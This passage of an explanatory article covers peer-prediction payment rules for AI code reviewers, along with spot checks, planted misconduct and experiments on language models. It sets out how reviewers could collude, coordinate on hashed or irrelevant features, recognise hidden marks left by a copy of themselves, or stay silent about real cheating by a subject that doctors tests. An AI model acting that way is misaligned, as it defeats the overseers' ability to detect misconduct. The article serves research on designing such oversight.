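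The guarantee is narrower than the one in the sealed-bid auction. "Whatever strategies the others use" covers only strategies in which each agent bases its report on its own signal, without communicating, and treats every repair in the same way. The repairs must look alike in advance, and the signals must take no effort to obtain. If reading a repair takes effort, no rule can make reading worthwhile for a reviewer whose peers do not read. The definition also leaves out bribes and rivalries, because it includes only the payments from the rule itself.

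Within these limits, Kong's rule also ensures that no combination of strategies earns agents more than honesty by everyone. The agents can hold different beliefs about how common cheating is, as long as they agree that the repairs are similar.

One drawback is that payments shrink even faster when misconduct is rare. With four repairs, each determinant averages 0.157, the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's award, so their product averages only 0.025. When subjects cheat 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.002, and fewer than 1% of four-repair sets earn a nonzero payment. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines how quickly the variance of such payments falls as agents complete more tasks. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, a later family of rules based on "volume mutual information" is meant partly to give agents better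 incentives to make an effort.

### Similar tasks, steady strategies and independent errors

All the rules based on counting assume that reviewers expect the same of every repair before reading it. If reviewers know that one subject cheats much more often than the rest, they may score higher by accusing it even after seeing "good", as can also happen under the peer truth serum.

The company could compare that subject's repairs only with each other, but the repairs must also be independent. If a subject cheats on all of its repairs or none, honest reports on two different repairs match as often as honest reports on the same one, so honest reviewers earn nothing. The company therefore has to compare them with repairs by other subjects with similar records, and it has to know which differences the reviewers can see. Reviewers might also coordinate on an irrelevant feature, such as the length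 of the change. Shnayder and colleagues say earlier models assumed this could not happen.

Some rules depend more than others on the assumption that an agent uses the same strategy on every repair. After finding one cheat, a reviewer built on a language model might be more likely to report cheating for the rest of its session. Shnayder and colleagues show that this does no harm under correlated agreement or Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if each reviewer sees the repairs in its own random order. Changing strategy from one repair to the next then earns the same average score as choosing randomly among those strategies, with the same probabilities, on every repair.

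The argument fails for the determinant rule because that rule multiplies two scores. Suppose a peer reports honestly on one half of the repairs and swaps "bad" and "good" on the other. One determinant is then positive on average and the other negative, which makes their product negative on average. An honest reviewer therefore loses points and would do better to say "good" every time.

Honesty can be the best strategy even if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because the rules only require their signals to be correlated. But the company may then reward the shared mistakes too. Suppose two reviewers are copies that always see the same thing, each as accurate as the reviewer in the running example, and a third reviewer never makes an error. When subjects cheat 20% of the time, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule awards each copy 0.365 points per repair when comparing it with the other copy, and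 0.224 when comparing it with the third reviewer. If the company averages over both possible peers, each copy earns 0.29 points and the perfect reviewer earns 0.22.

If the reviewers' errors had been independent, the ordinary reviewers would have earned 0.19 each and the perfect reviewer would have come first. Kong proves that payments under the determinant rule rank agents correctly, on average, if there are at least three informative agents and their errors are independent given the truth. A company that uses payments to decide which reviewers to keep should therefore use repairs whose answers it already knows to test for shared errors, so that it doesn't replace its best reviewer with another copy of an ordinary one.

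### Predicting one report from another

Counting pairs of reports becomes impossible when reviewers write in their own words, since two written reviews almost never match exactly. Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu published a design in 2023 that replaces the counts with a predictor. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it for language models. It has three roles:

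- The *source* is the agent whose report the company is scoring.
- The *target* is another agent that answered the same question.
- The *expert* predicts the target's report twice, first without seeing the source's report and then after seeing it.

The source's payment is the gain in the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what the target reported:

ln P(target's report | source's report) − ln P(target's report).

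Suppose the expert knows the probabilities in the second version of the running example. Before seeing the source's report, the expert expects the target to say "bad" with probability 0.135. If the source says "bad", the expert raises this probability to 0.307. The source then earns ln(0.307/0.135), or 0.82, if the target also says "bad", and loses 0.22 if the target says "good". If both say "good", the source earns 0.03. An honest source earns 0.016 on average, which is the Shannon mutual information between the two reports.

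The agents take turns as source and target, and the company scores each expert by the log rule. An agent receives nothing as a target, but it does not know which role its report will play. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how honest answers are related, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more.

When the expert is accurate, the payment for a pair of agents is the same whichever one is the source. In the example, a source that says "bad" to a target's "good" loses 0.22, and so does a source that says "good" to a target's "bad". A single pair therefore cannot show which agent is better informed, although Qiu and colleagues explain the method by saying that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the reverse. The better agent stands out only in a larger group, where its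 reports help to predict more of the others.

The same formula applies to free text because a language model can assign a probability to any passage, word by word, with or without another passage as context. If one reviewer writes that the repair makes test 14 pass without running the test, the model gives a much higher probability to a second review that also mentions test 14. The source earns credit for this detail even if the two reviews have no sentence in common. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024) is an early example of applying language models to peer prediction, in a peer-review setting.

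With the expert, the company also does not need reports on many similar repairs, because the expert supplies its own knowledge of how reports are related. But the company then depends on that knowledge being right, much as it depended on its own probabilities in the method of Miller and colleagues. If both reviewers began to call every repair good, an expert that learned this would predict "good" with certainty, and neither reviewer would earn anything. A language model that is no longer learning might keep predicting as if the reports were honest, and each reviewer would then earn 0.03 every time, almost twice the average for honesty.

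Experts and participants may also disagree about what is likely, since developers train models on different data. Qiu and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the method still works approximately if there are enough experts and participants and their beliefs come from the same population. Suppose that some agents believe the first version of the running example and others believe the second, and that the company wants 95% confidence that no agent can gain more than 0.01 by lying. The theorem guarantees this only with more than 10,000 experts and as many participants. Smaller groups may work in practice, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary.

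## Reporters who coordinate, and how much checking stops them

Peer prediction is much better at deterring a reviewer that lies alone than a group that lies together. A lone liar loses points because its reports match those of honest peers less often. Reviewers that all lie in the same way still match one another, so most of the rules pay them well. The table gives average pay per repair in the running example.

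| Payment rule | Probability of cheating | The lie | All honest | One reviewer lies | All lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for agreement | 0.2 | Always say "good" | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.05 | Accuse everyone | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule | 0.2 | Accuse if the change has an odd number of lines | 0.157 | 0 | 0.5 |

People have found the first of these lies without using any theory. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, discuss the ESP Game, which showed two players the same image and gave them points once they typed the same label. Players could agree to type "a" or "the" for every image, and a popular blog could spread the strategy.

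The 7.4 points under the peer truth serum would not last, because the rule awards fewer points for a report as it becomes more common. If the tally starts with 1,000 honest reports, the next 1,000 accusations earn about 2.8 points each on average, and the award keeps falling towards 1. But the group can do better by accusing only some subjects. Suppose the reviewers always agree and accuse a share s of the subjects. Once the tally has adjusted, they earn 1/s points for each subject they accuse and 1/(1 − s) for each of the rest. That averages 2 points whatever s is, compared with 1.2 for honest reviewers.

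The multi-task rule pays nothing to reviewers that always give the same report, so a colluding group must vary its reports from one repair to the next. It can base them on any varying feature that all members can see, such as whether a change has an odd number of lines. If about half of all changes do, these reports always match on the same repair and match half the time on different repairs, which earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Kong's determinant rule, under which honesty is a dominant strategy, has the same weakness. It pays 0.25 for reports based on the shared feature and 0.025 for truthful ones. The proof of dominance doesn't cover this case because it assumes that reviewers have only their own signals.

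A feature like this also takes no effort to observe. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Experiments testing peer prediction with people have had mixed results. The paper cites three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on an uninformative equilibrium.

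### Why reports alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as an odd variable name, happens to produce the same statistics as cheating. Reviewers that look for odd names flag 24% of repairs and agree with each other 79% of the time, exactly as honest reviewers do. A company that receives only the reports cannot tell which feature its reviewers are looking for, so it has to reward both kinds of reviewer equally. If the effort of reading the code is worth 1 point to a reviewer and spotting a name takes no effort, every reviewer is a point better off looking for names.

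Gao and colleagues prove that for every *universal* rule, there is a setting in which all the agents prefer some other equilibrium to the honest one. A rule is universal if it works for three or more agents and does not require the company to know in advance how signals are distributed.

Even when reading takes no effort, honesty may not pay best. If agents could report either of two patterns in equilibrium under the rule, and one pays more, the company may want the one that pays less. The proof shows only that no universal rule can guarantee that honesty pays best, not that it fails to in every setting. Honesty pays best when what the company wants to know happens to pay more than everything else the agents can all see, by enough to cover the effort.

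Radanovic calls multi-task rules "strongly truthful" if honesty is the best-paid equilibrium under them, and designs several. The proofs that rules have this property cover reviewers that ignore or blur their signals, but they assume that each reviewer sees only one thing about each repair. A reviewer that can also count lines has a second signal, and the proofs do not cover the case where everyone reports that one.

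### Making perfect agreement worthless

A company can rule out many of these patterns if it knows how often subjects cheat and how accurate its reviewers are, because the limit on universal rules then does not apply. Jurca and Faltings use this knowledge to design payments against several kinds of coalition. Their main idea is that honest reviewers make mistakes, so a group that always agrees is probably not reading what it reviews. In the first version of the running example, four honest reviewers all agree on only 61% of repairs.

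Their basic scheme compares each report with three others and pays if exactly two of them agree with it. In the running example, the company would pay 12.1 points for an accusation and 6.6 for a clean report in those cases. The only other payment would be a tiny amount to a reviewer that contradicts three others who all agree. After either signal, honesty is then at least 1 point better than lying, and honest reviewers average about 1.9 points. Reviewers that always say "good", or that all count lines, earn nothing because their reports always agree, and each of them would gain a little by reporting something different.

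The scheme needs at least four reports. With three, each reviewer has two peers. If exactly one peer agrees with the reviewer, the peers have filed one "bad" and one "good" report, whichever the reviewer filed. The company cannot reward a "bad" report more than a "good" one for that pair and also do the reverse.

Preventing coordination makes reports more expensive. With four reports, the lowest payments that keep a lone reviewer honest average about 1.2 points. But these payments reward unanimity, so four reviewers that accused everyone would earn 4.1 each. Jurca and Faltings also consider a weaker goal, which allows dishonest equilibria as long as at least one member earns less than honesty would pay. In their example of customers reviewing a plumber, this reduces the average payment from about 1.8 to 1.3.

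Reviewers that can assign roles in advance are harder to stop. Suppose three of the four always say "good" and the fourth always says "bad". The three earn 6.6 points each. The fourth earns almost nothing, but it would earn even less by joining them. Jurca and Faltings prove that when agents can assign roles this way, no payment scheme can make honesty the only equilibrium. A scheme can still break up this particular arrangement by paying the tiny amount for unanimity instead of dissent, so that the fourth reviewer prefers to join the others. With four reviewers, the only dishonest equilibria left are the two in which all four always give the same report, and those pay almost nothing.

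The analysis treats each set of reports as a one-time encounter. But AI agents that review many repairs together could take turns as the fourth reviewer, and each would then average almost 5 points per repair instead of 1.9. The arrangement would last as long as each agent valued future rounds more than the tiny amount it would gain by defecting.

Coalitions are easier to resist if some reviewers stay outside them and report honestly, even if the company does not know which ones.

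| Who colludes | What they can do | Can payments keep them honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on one way of reporting | Yes, with at least four reports |
| Everyone | Assign different roles beforehand | Dishonest equilibria remain, but they need not pay everyone better |
| Up to half | Assign roles, but not share payments | Usually, whatever the other colluders do |
| All but one | Share payments | Yes, but sometimes at an enormous price |
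| Everyone | Share payments, or compare signals before reporting | No |

The half-way limit arises because a larger coalition can submit enough false reports to cancel out the honest ones. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random examples and found payments that withstood the largest possible coalition in more than 95% of them. Resisting collusion added almost nothing to the average payment when fewer than a third of the agents colluded, but the added amount rose exponentially beyond that.

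Agents that share payments, as agents with the same owner might, act as one. In theory, one honest outsider is enough to deter them, because the company can treat the coalition as a single forecaster and score it on how well its reports predict the outsider's. In the plumber example with six reports, deterring an agent that controls three of them requires payments of up to 46 times the amount by which honesty has to earn more than lying. If the agent controls five, the largest payment is more than 5,500 times that amount. The company also has to know how many agents are colluding, since payments designed for one size of coalition may not deter a smaller one, though Jurca and Faltings think that in practice they would.

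The last row of the table has a short proof. If all the reviewers compare signals before reporting, each knows what the others will say if they are honest. Suppose a reviewer knows that two of its three peers will say "good". To keep it honest, the company must pay more for "bad" than for "good" if the reviewer saw "bad", and more for "good" than for "bad" if it saw "good". But the other reports are the same in both cases, so the company cannot do both.

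### Checking a few reports

An honest report is more useful to the company if the company can tell that it is honest. Gao and colleagues study *spot checks*, in which a trusted evaluator judges a random share of the cases. The evaluator can make mistakes but must be unbiased. It would be a teaching assistant for student essays and an engineer for the software company.

Two schemes both score a checked report against the evaluator's finding. For unchecked reports, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat fee. If reviewers can coordinate on a feature they can observe without effort, the company has to check more under the peer prediction scheme, even though that scheme uses additional information.

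The flat fee is the same whatever the reviewer says, so only the checks affect its choice. Let c be the effort of reading, and let S be how much more a reviewer that reads scores on a checked report than one that does not. Reading pays when the probability of a check, p, is above

p = c / S.

No other reviewer appears in this calculation, so honesty is a dominant strategy and there is nothing to coordinate on.

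The company cannot simply pay for checked reports that turn out to be right, because that rewards always saying "good" when cheating is rare. Gao and colleagues therefore adapt the multi-task rule, with the engineer's findings in place of a peer's reports. If the engineer is always right, an honest reviewer in the first version of the example averages 0.224 points per checked report, and one that does not read averages 0. Suppose the company multiplies this score by 100 and reading costs 1 point. The break-even checking rate is

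1 / 22.4 = 4.5%.

In the second version, where cheating is rarer, it is 15%.

Now suppose the company uses the multi-task rule on the unchecked repairs too, again multiplied by 100. Reviewers that all count lines earn 50 points on each unchecked repair, while honest ones earn 15.7. Call the difference G. Honesty is the better-paid equilibrium only if

p > (c + G) / (S + G) = (1 + 34.3) / (22.4 + 34.3) = 62%.

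If the company multiplies the peer payments by only 10, the rate falls to 17%. It approaches 4.5% as the peer payments approach zero.

The general theorem mainly requires that, with no checks and no cost of effort, there is an equilibrium in which all reviewers use their best strategy that does not involve reading, and that it pays each of them at least as much as honesty. Peer prediction then needs a checking rate to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium that is at least as high as the rate a flat fee needs to make honesty a dominant strategy. A reviewer whose peers all report a feature loses peer payments when it starts to read, and the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort.

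Gao and colleagues show that every universal rule they knew of meets this condition, including the peer truth serum, the multi-task rules and the robust form of the Bayesian truth serum. They assume that all agents see the feature perfectly and without effort, that it is unrelated to the truth, and that it points to each possible report equally often. Agents can create such a feature by hashing a description of the work, which means using a fixed formula to turn its text into an arbitrary number. This would be odd for students to do but is easy for a program. A later version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, reaches the same conclusions.

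The break-even rate is higher if the reviewer has more at stake than the effort of reading. The table shows the rates under the flat fee, with the checked score multiplied by 100.

| What the reviewer could gain | Cheating probability 0.2 | Cheating probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point by not reading | 4.5% | 15% |
| 10 points by hiding cheating it saw | 11% | 20% |
| 10 points by accusing work that looked honest | 34% | Impossible |

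In the last case, checking every repair would be enough only if the company multiplied the score by at least 130. Raising the multiplier lowers all the rates in proportion, so a multiplier of 1,000 reduces the 34% to 3.4%. Without a larger multiplier, the company may no longer need the reviewer, because with a fine of 40 points, an engineer's checks on more than a quarter of all repairs are enough to deter the subject without the reviewer.

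### When peer prediction is still worth using

The theorem compares how much checking each scheme needs to guarantee honesty when agents might coordinate. If they don't coordinate, honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction even with no checks, while a flat fee with no checks gives them no reason to read what they review. A company that can keep its reviewers apart, or that has almost no access to the truth, may still do better with peer prediction. The theorem doesn't cover rules that require knowing how signals are distributed, such as the four-report scheme.

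Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the principal nothing, as with grades or virtual points, so the principal only wants to minimize checks. They leave open which scheme is better when rewards are expensive. In their schemes, the principal chooses which cases to check without looking at the reports, but they suggest that using the reports to choose might catch uninformative equilibria with fewer checks. For example, a company that expects two honest reviewers to agree on 79% of repairs could send the engineer to check any pair that agrees on all of them.

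Another way to combine the two methods is to arrange reviewers in layers, as de Alfaro and others proposed in 2015 for student grading. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above it. The top layer has a reason to be honest, so the next layer does too, and so on down. With layers of 10, 100 and 1,000 reviewers, the company would check fewer than 1% of them. The theorem does not apply to this scheme because the scheme treats agents differently, but each agent must know which layer it is in. A top reviewer would then know that its report influences the pay of many others, which makes it an obvious target for a bribe.

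Some practical evidence supports simple checks. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system based on spot checks and a flat reward worked well over three years in a large university class. Radanovic cites a study in which workers screening résumés online became significantly more accurate when their pay depended on agreeing with a human resources expert.

### Planting misconduct for the reviewer to find

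Random checks become less useful as subjects become more honest. If only 1% of repairs involve cheating, the checking rate at which careful reading breaks even in the example rises to 72%, because a careful reviewer has so little to find. If subjects never cheated, a reviewer could say "good" without looking and always be right, which would leave subjects free to cheat again.

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes that the principal make the reviewer responsible for the quality of its monitoring. In the 2010 working paper version, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. She has no time to check his work. If she paid him for reporting a mismatch, he would report one without counting, and if she paid him a fixed wage, he would not count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she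 pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In the case of a repairing agent and its reviewer, the company would sometimes secretly tell the repairing agent to doctor the tests. Suppose it does so in 5% of tasks, and the repairing agent is otherwise honest. The company pays the reviewer 30 points for accusing a repairing agent that was told to cheat and 1.58 points for clearing one that was not. It pays nothing if the reviewer clears an agent that was told to cheat or accuses one that was not.

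A reviewer that always says "good" without reading earns 0.95 × 1.58 = 1.5 points on average. One that always says "bad" earns 0.05 × 30, which is also 1.5. If the reviewer reads the repair and reports what it saw, with the usual error rates, it earns

0.95 × 0.9 × 1.58 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.55.

That leaves 1.55 after the effort of reading, so reading is slightly better than guessing. The company doesn't need an engineer, because it already knows what it told the subject to do.

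The reviewer earns nothing for accusing a subject that cheated on its own initiative. Once it has read a repair, it still does best to report any cheating it sees, because it cannot tell real cheating from planted cheating. But real cheating makes reading less worthwhile, and if subjects cheat in more than about 5% of the unplanted tasks, the reviewer earns more by guessing. Doubling both payments raises that limit to about 50%.

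The subject is paid only if it was told to be honest and the reviewer cleared it. Rahman adds that the reviewer need not read every repair. The company can ask the reviewer to read a random few without telling the subject, and raise the subject's pay on those tasks to compensate.

The subject cannot always be honest under this scheme, because the reviewer would then stop reading. Rahman shows that the principal can get as close to full honesty as it likes by planting cases more rarely, but the payments grow without limit. Planting cases in 1% of tasks would require paying the reviewer 150 points for each one caught, and planting them in 0.1% would require 1,500. If payments are capped, the company has to accept some planted misconduct.

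The principal may be able to make the misconduct it requests harmless. Rahman points out that it could ask the worker for any trivial action, such as changing the colour of his socks. For a code reviewer, only careful reading should reveal the action, or the reviewer will learn to look for it and ignore the tests.

Rahman proves that no one then has to monitor the reviewer for subtler ways of shirking. If a shortcut changes the pattern of reports in any situation the principal could create, the principal can set up that situation and penalize the shortcut. A reviewer whose shortcut never changes the pattern is still detecting everything it should, so the principal gains nothing by stopping it.

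Many organizations already plant test cases. Rahman mentions that airport inspectors sometimes see images of bombs superimposed on their screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, workers who check image quality sometimes receive images whose quality is already known.

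### Keeping the instruction secret

In most of these examples the planted case comes from the principal or its investigators, but in the software company's version it comes from the subject, which can tell the reviewer about it. A reviewer that knows the subject's instructions earns 3 points without reading anything, about 1.45 more than it would by working honestly. The subject can also cheat on any task that was not planted, because the reviewer will clear it. Rahman calls this vulnerability to collusion a notable weakness of these contracts.

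The principal can make the subject's messages to the reviewer less believable by paying the subject whenever the reviewer clears it, whether or not it was told to cheat. The subject then always wants the reviewer to think the work is honest, so the reviewer learns nothing from what it says. But Rahman acknowledges that two agents who can trade will get around this, because the reviewer can buy the information. He argues that adding a second worker would make collusion-proof payments possible.

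Colluders may be detectable because they are too accurate. In the example, an honest reviewer catches 80% of planted cases and wrongly accuses 10% of honest subjects. A reviewer that knows the instructions makes no mistakes except deliberate ones, and it loses 30 points each time it deliberately misses a planted case.

With AI agents, the company controls what each agent can read, so it can remove the subject's instructions and messages from the files it gives the reviewer. This may not be enough if the subject can mark its code in a way that a copy of the same model would recognize. The company could avoid this leak by having a separate program plant cheating in some honest repairs after the subject has finished. The subject would then have no secret to sell, but the planted cheating might not look like the subject's own. A reviewer that noticed the difference could collect the reward for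 every planted case and stay silent about the real ones.

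## Tests on language models

In at least two studies, researchers have applied peer prediction to language models by scoring answers to exam-style questions. The right answers were known, so the researchers could check whether correct answers scored higher. No agent accused another of misconduct or had anything to gain by lying. The studies therefore show more about whether the scoring rules work on what models write than about whether they would deter a reviewer from lying.

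### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. In this method, an expert uses a source's answer to predict a target's answer. They rewrote the questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. In the main experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

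The expert used the source's answer to a new question to predict the target's, and never had to decide whether an answer was right. To help it, the researchers first showed it both participants' answers to three earlier questions.

The researchers deliberately lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each time making the answer with the higher peer-prediction score more likely relative to the other. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training recovered less when a model graded the answers directly instead, even if the grader had 7 billion parameters.

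A model as small as the expert could answer few of these questions itself, so the result is good evidence that a weak expert can supply a useful training signal. But three of the four participants were honest, and their answers helped to predict one another. The damaged model also learned from a fixed set of answers, so it could not discover new ones that scored well without being true. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method withstands optimization pressure, but a reviewer that trained on its own reports for many rounds would put the method under much more pressure.

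### Small experts and small judges

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave honest instructions to some copies of a model and deceptive instructions to others, then checked how well the scores distinguished them. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores distinguished honest from deceptive copies better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were more than 100 times larger. Models that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

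Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, who must rely on what an informant says if unable to work out the answer alone, but otherwise has little use for it. The scoring formula also gives a source less to gain when the expert already considers the target's answer likely. If the expert gives that answer a 90% probability, a source can earn at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. At 10%, a source can earn up to 2.3, so the scores for a helpful answer and a misleading one can differ much more.

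The method might simply reward similarity to an honest majority. To test this, the researchers used three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and small experts still did better. They found the same pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback rather than instructions to lie.

A test of whether the scores predict correct answers gave less favourable results. The test used four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

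| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. A likely reason is that a capable expert can predict a correct answer without help, but needs to see one model's mistake to predict that another will make it. Three of the four participants belonged to the same family and were smaller than the expert, so they probably shared many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations are always low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. This explains only part of the low values, since a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated right answers from an equal number of wrong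 ones would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness, and it cannot explain a negative correlation.

The results look better when averaged by field. The overall correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' beliefs differ less in scientific fields, which would come closer to meeting their theorem's conditions.

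An expert's usefulness depends on more than its size. When the researchers compared one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. The 44% came from an expert with 3 billion parameters and participants with 7 billion, even though the expert's smaller size should have helped. With Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, the honest copy scored higher on 66% to 81% of questions, although none of the participants were larger than the expert. With Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, the range was 53% to 67%. A company would have to test candidate experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, rather than choose the smallest.

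The method also requires the company to read the expert's word-by-word probabilities, which some providers do not disclose. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) implements an alternative that only asks a model whether two texts come from the same source. It estimates the kind of mutual information found by adding up the absolute values of the entries in the Delta matrix. A company could ask the model, for example, whether two written reviews concern the same repair.

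### When half of the participants deceive

The theorems behind the method cover a participant that lies alone. To see what happens when several lie, Qiu and colleagues told one, two or three of four Llama participants to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher.

A 360-million-parameter expert partly reversed this. Honest participants still did better than deceptive ones when two of the four deceived, but the results were mixed when three did.

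A simplified example shows how the expert's knowledge could make this difference. Suppose each question has five possible answers. Honest participants always give the right answer. Each deceiver gives a wrong answer, and any two deceivers choose the same one 70% of the time because it seems the most convincing to both. The expert has learned from earlier questions who deceives. The table gives each participant's average score, added up over the other three participants.

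| Deceivers among four | Expert knows the right answer: honest participant | Expert knows the right answer: deceiver | Expert does not know: honest participant | Expert does not know: deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

An expert that knows the right answer learns only from deceivers, whose answers reveal which falsehood another deceiver will probably choose. Like the number of lines in a code change, the falsehood is then a second thing that participants can see and coordinate on. An expert that doesn't know the right answer learns from both honest sources and deceivers, but it learns more from the honest ones because true answers always agree and false ones sometimes differ. With three deceivers, this advantage no longer outweighs their numbers.

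Even so, one of three deceivers in the example could raise its score from 1.4 to 2.1 by becoming honest, because it could then help to predict the other honest participant. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues used the small expert and compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching, honesty earned more overall, however many participants deceived. But if all four deceive in the example, none of them gains by stopping. The experiments also changed the model family along with the size of the expert, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing Mistral-7B rather than from using a smaller model.

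### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use Kong's determinant rule instead of an expert. One model, the generator, answers a question, and three others, the discriminators, each judge whether the answer is correct. The researchers apply the rule to every pair of discriminators over a batch of eight questions, and each discriminator receives the sum of the rewards from its two pairs. The generator sometimes tries to produce a correct answer and sometimes an incorrect one, and it earns a reward when the discriminators' majority verdict matches its aim.

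The discriminators then adjust their verdicts using a learning rule called online mirror descent. For each question, the new probability of a verdict is proportional to

old probability × exp(η·g),

where g measures how much the payment would rise if the discriminator gave that verdict more often, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a discriminator calls an answer correct with probability 0.6, and g is 5 points higher for "correct" than for "incorrect". With η at 0.1, the value the researchers used, the odds of "correct" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.5, or about 2.5, and the probability rises to 0.71. If g stayed the same, ten rounds would take it above 0.99. The rule changes the probabilities attached to verdicts and leaves the model's parameters alone, so no retraining is needed.

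Chen and colleagues prove that each agent's average shortfall relative to the best fixed policy shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. They also claim that the agents settle on truthful verdicts.

They ran ten rounds on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of the discriminators' majority vote after the game, the best single discriminator before the game, and the strongest of the four other methods they tried.

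| Question set | Best discriminator before the game | Strongest other method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The other methods also took a majority vote, and the two weaker discriminators often made it less accurate. Compared with the best discriminator alone, the gain on MMLU is 8 percentage points rather than 11. On GPQA, where each question has four options, all results are below the 25% expected from guessing.

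On MMLU, the discriminators' individual scores rose from 42%, 46% and 63% to between 68% and 69%. Their only new information about the questions came through payments that depended on their peers' verdicts, so the weaker models appear to have moved towards their peers instead of reporting their own first impressions more faithfully.

That is useful in a quiz, but it means the proof no longer applies. Kong's result assumes that each agent bases its report on its own signal and applies the same strategy to every question. A discriminator that revises its verdict on question 7 because of how its peers voted on it violates both assumptions. A group of reviewers that learned to do this would come to share one another's mistakes, and the company would lose the independent opinions it was paying for.

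Chen and colleagues argue that the discriminators' errors are independent because the models run separately. But copies of a model can still make the same mistakes when run separately, and the generator and one of the discriminators were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second discriminator was also built on a Qwen model.

The proof that the agents settle on the truth also assumes that each model starts close to a truthful policy and stays close to it. The determinant rule has other equilibria further from that policy, including one in which every discriminator gives the same verdict on everything and earns nothing. The test did not show whether the payments could move models out of such an equilibrium, because none of them started in one.

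### From exam answers to accusations

Chen and colleagues say their method is limited to factual questions. Both methods would also be harder to use for accusations, for several reasons. One is that misconduct is rare. Suppose two discriminators are as accurate as the reviewers in the running example and judge eight answers, half of which are wrong. The determinant rule then gives each an average of 2.2 points for honesty. If they instead review eight repairs, and subjects cheat 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.08, about 28 times less.

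A second difference is that an accusation is often a yes-or-no report. In the five-answer example, the small expert favoured honest participants because false answers varied more than true ones. If the only possible reports are "bad" and "good", each true report has only one false alternative. A reviewer that always reports the opposite of what it saw then reveals as much as an honest reviewer, and an expert that has seen its earlier reports can correct for the reversal. Written reviews would restore some of the variety, because two reviewers that independently invent an offence would probably invent different details.

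The deceivers in the experiments also lied about every question. A reviewer protecting a partner might lie about only one repair in a hundred. Such rare lies would barely change an average over thousands of tasks, and a training algorithm might not learn to avoid them.

### Whether models follow the payments

Qiu and colleagues used the scores to choose training examples, and Chen and colleagues used them to adjust probabilities. Neither study offered the models a reward, but the agents in the deposit simulation were told what they could gain and lose. Larger deposits reduced collusion.

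*PROVE* (2026) provides evidence that models can also learn from payments without any change to their parameters. Its agents have to decide whether to accept a peer's work when they have no evidence that the work is sound. Over repeated episodes, agents that learn from feedback increasingly accept such work because the rewards favour doing so. They learn through their private notes on earlier episodes, and collusion appears only after enough feedback has accumulated. A company that tested its AI reviewers on only a few cases could therefore miss that they would later stop checking.

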